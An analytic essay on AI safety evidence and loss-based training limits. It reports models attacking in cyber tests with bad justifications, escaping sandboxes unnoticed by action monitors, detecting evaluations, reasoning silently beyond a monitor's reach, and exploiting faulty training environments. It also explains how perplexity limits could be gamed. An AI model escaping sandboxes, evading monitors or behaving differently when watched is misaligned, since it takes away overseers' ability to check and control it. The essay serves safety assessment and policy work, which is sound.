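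It is less clear that these runs were accidents. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model through simulated copies of the evaluation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The cause doesn't change the 21 per cent figure, but it matters a great deal if the company hopes to fix the problem by telling the agent which computers are real.

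### When the model would be the thief

For the early version of the research agent, the argument against deliberate theft is short:

1. Testers order the agent to steal the weights, and it fails.
2. Therefore it can't steal them, whoever wants it to.
3. Therefore it won't steal them on its own initiative.

With the later version, the first line is false, so the second fails too. The company can still assert the third if it adds a propensity claim as a premise, namely that the agent will almost never try to steal the weights in the jobs it will do. Without that claim, the company would have to rely on safeguards that would stop the theft whatever the agent tried, and test them by having the agent attack them.

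An AISI experiment shows how much claims about what a model can do may differ from claims about what it will do. Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (isolated environments) while a monitor watched only the models' actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed from the weakest sandbox in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs across the experiment. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. An inability argument has to use the 45 per cent figure, because someone with the weights could train the refusals away. Neither figure measures how often the model would try to escape if nobody told it to, which is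 what the company with the research agent needs to know.

The required rate of attempts is also extremely low. If half of attempts succeed, keeping expected thefts below 0.01 a year requires fewer than one attempt in 5 million jobs, or one in 50 years of the agent's work. Testers can't establish a rate this low by counting attempts, which is much of the reason claims about goals are appealing. If the agent has no goal that stolen weights would serve, it has no reason to attempt theft in any of the 5 million jobs, including kinds of job that nobody has tested.

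Anthropic made a claim of this sort about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. As METR (2026) restates it, if Anthropic keeps training models in its usual way, the next ones are fairly unlikely to end up with "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* lists three grounds for what the company would expect of the model before looking at its behaviour: experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned.

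In its review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the model's record of behaviour, and it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

### When a count is enough

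If future use resembles the tests, the company can use the measured rate to predict future behaviour without knowing its cause. Insurers price car accidents without a theory of each driver's character. A company with a research agent is in a fairly good position to do the same, because it can monitor real jobs instead of inventing test cases, and next year's jobs will probably be much like this year's.

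To study how a model would behave before it is in use, UK AISI has to simulate that use. It has built a simulation in which the model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company. UK AISI first tested Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 this way. It later used an expanded simulation to measure how prone Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and two older models were to sabotage safety research. UK AISI considers determining whether models would misbehave if they got the chance a much harder scientific problem than testing what they can do.

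We may need to know an agent's goals because how often it misbehaves may depend on a condition that hasn't changed yet. Suppose the agent does 100,000 jobs under a strict monitor and never tries to take the weights. Then the monitor fails for a weekend. The clean record is a good guide to that weekend if the agent had no interest in the weights, but not if it was waiting for an opportunity. In that case, another 100,000 monitored jobs wouldn't have helped.

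A similar failure of prediction has already happened, though the reason isn't known. In September 2026 Anthropic examined incidents in which its models had caused trouble during cybersecurity tests, and admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It found no single root cause in Mythos 5's training. The audits could have failed because they were too unlike the situations that produced the incidents, which could happen even if the models had no hidden goal.

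It may often be right to aim for a claim of intermediate strength, that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. Cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for how far this is true. The company could run 1,000 jobs with the monitor visibly on and 1,000 with it apparently off, and do the same for jobs where the weights are or aren't within reach. If the rates of unsafe behaviour match, the company has some reason to expect similar rates in new conditions, without having to say what the agent wants.

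Frequencies should usually be enough for ordinary accidents, but for deliberate harm the company also needs evidence that they hold when stakes and oversight change. A claim about the agent's goals becomes hard to avoid when nobody can convincingly stage the relevant situation, such as the agent's first real chance to escape human control, and such a claim is also hardest to check in those cases.

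### What suspicion does to the evidence

Comparing an agent's behaviour on monitored and unmonitored jobs only works if the agent believes that the unmonitored jobs are unmonitored. If it thinks both are tests, the comparison doesn't show how it behaves when no one is watching. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

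If a model raises the possibility of a test in 96 per cent of runs, a clean result can lose most of its value as evidence. When a model behaves well in all of 1,000 runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3 per cent. If a sceptic counts only the 40 runs in which it never raised the possibility of a test, the limit rises to about 7 per cent. Those 40 runs may also have contained little to arouse suspicion or tempt the model.

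That is the harshest way to count, because it can include cases where a model considers that it is being tested, decides that it isn't, and carries on. It can also include cases where a model concludes that it is being tested and behaves exactly as it would otherwise, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude in its written principles. The percentage shows that the model had the information it would need to behave differently in tests, but not that it used that information.

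Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Suppose the rate of unsanctioned actions fell from 21 to 2 per cent. If better training caused the fall, the company with the research agent can plan on 2 per cent. If the newer model behaves better only because it detects the test, the rate may be closer to 21 per cent on jobs that the agent classifies as real. Anthropic had already seen the biased reasoning behind one of its September cases become less common across its released models. It attributed this to changes in training, with some evidence but not proof.

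When a model suspects it is being graded, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones. The model has a reason to behave well, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave when unwatched. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation, where nobody real would get hurt. Their results support this advice, because the model had poor reasons for thinking it was in a simulation.

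Evidence from real use is also getting weaker, because it depends on someone noticing what the model did. In the sandbox experiment, a monitor that saw only actions missed nearly half of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts in the weakest environment. It caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

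### A use for loss in forecasting the evidence

Training loss can help assess when monitoring will work, although it doesn't predict behaviour. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. They work best on tasks the model can't do without writing out its steps. How difficult a task it can do without writing them out is a matter of capability, so it may be possible to forecast this from loss.

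Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models solve problems without written steps and how well they control the content of their written steps, as proxies for how easily the models can be monitored through their reasoning. They found that lower base-model loss and some architecture changes improve silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the written steps. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as developers scale them. This matters to their employer, OpenAI, which treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases.

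The change can be quick. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

If planning a theft of the weights would take a skilled person half an hour of thought, a research agent limited to 6 minutes of silent reasoning would have to write down much of the plan, where the monitor could find it. An agent capable of 40 minutes might write nothing incriminating. If the company has measured silent reasoning in several of its models and plotted it against their losses, it can forecast the next model's loss before training and use the plot to estimate how much reasoning that model will likely be able to do silently. If the estimate is too high for the monitor to be reliable, the company knows in advance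 that it needs other evidence about the agent's behaviour.

The forecast would be rough, partly because a minute of plotting a theft may not be equivalent to a minute of mathematics. A change in architecture can also make the curve inaccurate. draganover mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. If so, a curve fitted to models of the usual design might have underestimated it. Changes in reinforcement learning could make the written steps less trustworthy without changing base-model loss. Since these other influences mostly make monitoring harder, the company should treat a forecast from loss as the latest point at which the monitor might stop being reliable, not the expected one.

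Still, forecasting silent reasoning is a better use of loss than inferring conduct from it. Anthropic already treats silent reasoning as a capability that bears on misalignment. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the relevant capabilities. draganover wants all leading companies to publish how silent reasoning relates to loss in their models, as OpenAI has done.

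### A prediction from 2025

Early in 2025 AI companies still relied mostly on the argument that their models were too weak to do serious harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicting that such "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Models were quickly catching up with experts on tests. On a task of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent within about two months of the test's release, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. Lawrence Chan of METR expected companies to argue instead that a model couldn't do dangerous things while people were watching it closely.

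A year later, companies still used inability arguments, but on much weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that models had by then reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. People who work with a model every day know something about its limits, but their opinions are much weaker evidence than a test the model clearly fails.

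Anthropic also began to use inability to support its trust in what it had observed of a model's behaviour, rather than to show directly that the model can't do damage. In the February report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, one of the main claims is that the model is unable to undermine the alignment assessment, the set of tests and investigations into how it behaves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August opens its case on misalignment with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that various kinds of misalignment are unlikely or would do little harm, and that the company would probably contain the damage from most of the rest. A safety case with this structure needs both capability evidence and propensity evidence.

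In its August report on an unreleased model, Anthropic was also less confident in its capability evidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

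Shlegeris was therefore right about the direction, and roughly right about when tests would stop serving as direct proof of safety. He was wrong if he meant that companies would stop making inability arguments, since Anthropic was still making one eighteen months later about a model's ability to deceive it. According to the August report, that argument could fail if covert capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes, if evaluation awareness is more common than it believes, or if capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

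OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI regards a full safety case as a goal to work towards, and concedes that it will be hard to make one for an AI model as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

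## Loss limits as triggers for further safety evidence

A rule like OpenAI's, which requires developers to document safety before a run continues, doesn't specify how much evidence each run needs. Thorough testing can take months, so developers can't repeat all of it for every model. Training loss might help them decide when to run the full set of tests. This use avoids several of the problems with loss as evidence, because loss wouldn't have to show that a model is safe.

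Companies already use capability results as evidence. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others justify releasing a model partly by pointing to upper bounds on its risk. If the bound is wrong, the company could release a dangerous model believing it is safe. A trigger is a level at which the developer must collect more evidence. It works like a smoke alarm, which doesn't identify what is burning. Burnt toast may set it off, but checking takes only a few minutes.

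Suppose a company agrees to run three months of extra tests once a model's loss falls to 0.70. If that is earlier than necessary, the company loses three months, a small enough delay that it can set the limit cautiously. Nobody has to predict whether the model will steal passwords, because the company will test for that once the model exists. Open Philanthropy also points out that if-then commitments, in which a company promises to act if a model crosses a threshold, suit people with a range of beliefs about AI progress, though they rely on accurate evaluations.

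A loss limit can give a reason to add tests, but not to drop any. People may mistake a model's not having reached the limit for proof that it is safe. A company that skips tests because its model is still at 0.75 is assuming that models at 0.75 can't do serious harm. That inability argument has no evidence behind it, and Claude models have already worked around restrictions on real websites.

### Pachocki's proposal

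Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reproduces the paragraph in which Pachocki sets out the plan. It has four steps:

1. Developers agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity "and other measurements".
2. They agree on a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.
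3. No developer crosses the limit until the milestone has been reached.
4. They then set further limits in the same way.

Pachocki also wants developers to agree, before anyone uses such models, on how to evaluate them and attack the safety cases for them.

凤凰网 lists his reasons for choosing loss. Loss covers a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. It may indicate abilities that nobody is testing for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own. Measuring it this early is especially useful for a trigger, because a company can stop before it has built the finished agent.

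Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He bases this expectation partly on what happened at about 0.76. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) recounts that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at that level, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki also expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested. If he is right, new abilities will arrive as evidence about behaviour becomes less reliable.

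"We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). He has not said where that point should be. A limit of 0.70 would stop developers just before the range that worries him, but that is an inference from his forecast. Several of his colleagues replied to critics that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal.

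### The condition for going on

The milestone concerns behaviour, so a loss limit only postpones the need to predict what models will try to do. For example, a company might stop training at a loss of 0.70 and build a monitor that reads the network's internal activations. It tests the monitor on its current model and on copies trained to sabotage code, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the sabotage. If the company then wants to train a model to 0.67 and rely on the monitor, it has to assume that the new model won't behave in ways the monitor misses. It can't test that assumption before the new model exists.

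Postponing the question still helps. The company can study a real model at a loss of 0.70 instead of guessing about it from a model at 0.76, and the best forecasts of propensity so far are for existing models. It can also make the next step small, so that the new model is less likely to differ much from the one it has tested. And a milestone about monitoring requires less than a claim about motives, because the company has to show only that it would notice an attempt at sabotage and could stop it, whatever the reason.

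In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that we don't know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is safe, and are unlikely to find out soon. If so, a milestone that required such evidence would turn the first limit into an indefinite stop, and companies losing money at the limit would want an easier one. They would be less able to weaken the milestone if they had fixed the test, the pass mark and the judge beforehand. Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to current monitors, specifies none of these.

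### Comparing companies on one scale

A common limit needs a common unit, and loss per token isn't one. Take a tokenizer whose tokens average 4 bytes of text and another whose tokens average 3. To compare models that use them, divide by the length of a token:

loss per byte = loss per token / average bytes per token

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop a company with 3-byte tokens much sooner than one with 4-byte tokens. The first would reach the limit at a loss of 0.233 per byte, while the second could continue until 0.175. Equally good predictors with a loss of 0.175 per byte would have a loss of 0.525 per token with 3-byte tokens, 0.70 with 4-byte tokens and 0.875 with 5-byte tokens. Either company could therefore improve its model further before reaching the limit by switching to longer tokens.

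Davidmanheim raises this objection because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff answered that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right about the arithmetic, but Davidmanheim also objects to how OpenAI made the offer, arguing that a company acting in good faith wouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair.

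Measuring per byte doesn't correct for differences between texts, and each company measures loss on its own code. Tokenizers alone probably don't explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2's 0.237, because OpenAI's tokens would have to be 3.2 times as long as Anthropic's on average, and tokenizers rarely differ that much. The companies would need to measure their models on the same text, and that text would have to be secret, since a developer could train on a public test set.

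Ivanov did something close to this with public models, using nine datasets of text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs. Outsiders can't do the same with an unreleased model, because they don't have its weights. An evaluator working inside the company could, if they brought the text and the company agreed not to keep a copy. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, provides for outside checks.

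O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that loss "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a credential that gives software access to a service). That is a good reason not to use low or high loss as evidence of safety. A loss limit can still trigger further tests without predicting what the agent will do, as long as the model reaches the limit early enough for someone to find out. O'Shei would put tests of task completion, access limits and safe behaviour at the checkpoints, and a company could run those tests when its model reached the loss limit.

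### A limit that misses post-training

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov finds that about half of the recent progress among public reasoning models didn't depend on lower loss, and concludes that a loss cap could at most halve the pace of progress, which might be worthwhile. But the developers of these models were free to improve pretraining as well. Under a cap, they would move people and computing power to post-training, so progress at fixed loss could speed up.

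Training loss doesn't capture the capabilities a model gains in post-training. This matters more when a loss limit is used to trigger a demand for further safety evidence than when it is used to slow progress. A limit that slows progress by a third still has some effect, but a trigger that misses the most dangerous model has failed. Pachocki's proposal would therefore need a second trigger after post-training, which his phrase "and other measurements" allows.

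### How a developer could raise its loss

Kaplan's next objection is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target. A developer could avoid the limit by making its loss look worse, with almost no downside, because neither customers nor staff use the loss directly. According to 凤凰网, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other objectives alongside next-token prediction, and letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. Doing these things doesn't necessarily weaken the final model. A company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie than a manipulated loss.

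It would take little tampering to raise a model's reported loss. Suppose a model reserves 5 per cent of its probability for junk tokens that never occur. The probability of every real token falls by a factor of 0.95, so the loss rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 0.751. The ranking of the real tokens would stay the same, and one line of software could remove the junk before the model reached customers. Ivanov gives an even simpler example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could have almost any abilities.

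An auditor could easily catch the junk tokens by deleting them and measuring the loss again. A changed learning-rate schedule would be harder to challenge, since developers change schedules for ordinary reasons too.

Loss can also rise with accuracy when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model. If a model becomes more confident, its accuracy has to rise enough to make up for it. On questions with two options, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.44. A model that is right 92 per cent of the time but always gives its choice 0.999 has a loss of 0.55, because each mistake adds so much to the loss. A limit triggered when loss falls below 0.50 would stop only the less accurate model.

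Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, but concedes that deliberately worsening it on a given dataset would be trivial. Stein-Perlman thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a company cares about. So the limit could work among companies that want it to work, but an auditor would need access to the model and its training records to enforce it on an unwilling company.

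### Which kind of training is riskier?

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe, because companies would apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even include ordinary next-token prediction in that later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. The Rupture Brief quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

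Reinforcement learning also strengthens behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the task. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网 reports that some of the company's recent alignment incidents were linked to faulty environments. A base model, by contrast, is trained on a simple objective. In Anthropic's experience, more capable base models generalise better from alignment training.

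Kaplan supports this with automated alignment audits of four models from the same round of post-training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest base model to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores fall steadily, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't address the case he fears. To test that, Anthropic would have to give a small base model much more reinforcement learning and compare it with an equally capable model whose capability came more from pretraining.

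Lowering pretraining loss also carries a risk, because models can do more unwritten reasoning as loss falls. Kaplan accepts this, and mentions that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning on request better than earlier models did. He replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. A better monitor helps if there is reasoning to read, but it can't recover a plan that was never written down. Moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily protect monitoring either, because reinforcement learning can also give a model more control over its written reasoning. Nobody has shown which of the two is worse overall. The case against capping only pretraining is still strong, because such a cap leaves reinforcement learning unrestricted.

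Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track several other things with it:

- general ability after post-training, on an index such as the ECI
- the ability to evade monitoring, in tests designed for that purpose
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in the work

These could also be triggers, with further tests due as soon as any one crossed its limit. The loss limit would trigger tests early for a much stronger base model, and the index limit would trigger them later for a model like o3. More triggers would mean more false alarms, but failing to test a model that needed it would usually be far worse than spending a few weeks on testing.

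凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan wants to combine these measures with an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it to develop stronger AI. This would give evaluators time to test the model, whatever its loss. But a few days is short for a trial with human volunteers, and too short to learn much about rare behaviour.

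### Where to put the limit

Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use loss as evidence. *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* quotes an older form of the complaint, that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text.

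The objection matters less for a trigger. A company can agree to test for new abilities at a loss of 0.70 without knowing what they will be. But it needs some reason to choose 0.70 rather than 0.72 or 0.65, and a dangerous ability that appeared at 0.71 would arrive before the tests. Several limits close together would be safer than one. If they were 0.03 apart, OpenAI would reach one about every ten weeks at its fastest recent pace, or about every six months at its long-run average.

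Evenly spaced limits might not mark equal steps in ability. According to KIberblick, Pachocki admits that nobody knows how low loss can go, and that small improvements near the floor could correspond to large leaps. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 per cent of the loss that better models could still remove if the floor is 0.50, but 75 per cent if the floor is 0.68. A developer could reduce the spacing as it learns more, but it would be learning from the same models that the limits are supposed to catch.

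### Limiting compute instead

Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development. He mainly objects that a limit on finished models lets companies keep improving their methods while they wait. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a similar warning from Anthropic. A company could stop at a loss of 0.70 for a year, develop much better algorithms on small models, and drop well below 0.68 soon after the limit lifted. Stein-Perlman adds that if China stole those algorithms, the pause would probably end suddenly. His second choice is a delay before companies deploy new models.

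Such a cap needs a definition of what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would apply consistently and that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work to avoid it. The simplest option is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety work and outside access to models, so that companies can use their remaining compute for these activities. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that use little compute.

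Compute also has problems as a measure. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that most 2026 Claude models were trained with under 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. backslashN calls this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the Mythos and Fable models may have used more.

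The figure most weakens thresholds for a single training run. 凤凰网 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, and that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. A cap on a company's total research compute is less vulnerable, because even a final run that uses little compute depends on many experiments, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Loss doesn't register better algorithms while they sit unused, but it does as soon as they improve a base model. On Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason.

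### Thresholds companies already have

Similar triggers existed before Pachocki's proposal. In their safety frameworks, some companies name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

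Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of these frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommend pairing each risk threshold with a safeguard threshold. If a model reached the first, the company would have to show that its safeguards reach the second, or pause. They also recommend a safety margin below each threshold, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

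The companies' texts fell well short of this. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let companies lower their standards together. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The scores reflect what companies wrote, not what they do, and some have since revised their frameworks.

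One of its findings strengthens the case for a loss limit. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen beforehand, such as biological weapons and hacking. A capability threshold only works for a danger that someone has already named and built a test for, whereas Pachocki's limit would apply at a given loss whether or not anyone had thought of the danger. The two are complementary, because a capability threshold can catch an ability that came from reinforcement learning, which a loss limit would miss.

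The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines forecasts with evidence about behaviour. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of models posing systemic risk can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and must then give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under the July 2025 text, signatories should define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They should also run lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. A level of loss could easily serve as a trigger point too. But the Code also lists model propensities, including misalignment with human intent, among the sources of risk, so a signatory can't complete its assessment with a capability forecast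 alone.

### What the companies have promised

No company has yet committed to a common loss limit. KIberblick described Pachocki's proposal in November as an offer rather than a standard, as long as other companies didn't publish comparable figures. Anthropic has since published its losses, but on its own scale.

In his essay *We must pace the frontier*, from 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together. Companies have since acted separately. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on alignment and the security of its weights. Neither company made its pause depend on a level of loss.

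*DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist but no chief executives. The letter doesn't bind anyone to use the tools.

The White House accord on superintelligence also seems to leave the details for later. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman writes that companies agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that discussing perplexity could help. By his account, companies have not yet promised to set a loss limit but might add one to the accord.

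A company could make its limit harder to abandon by writing it into its published safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A limit stated as a loss figure on a named text, with a named auditor, would be much easier to enforce than a promise to pause "as appropriate". But for companies of this size, the fine would be trivial compared with the cost of stopping.
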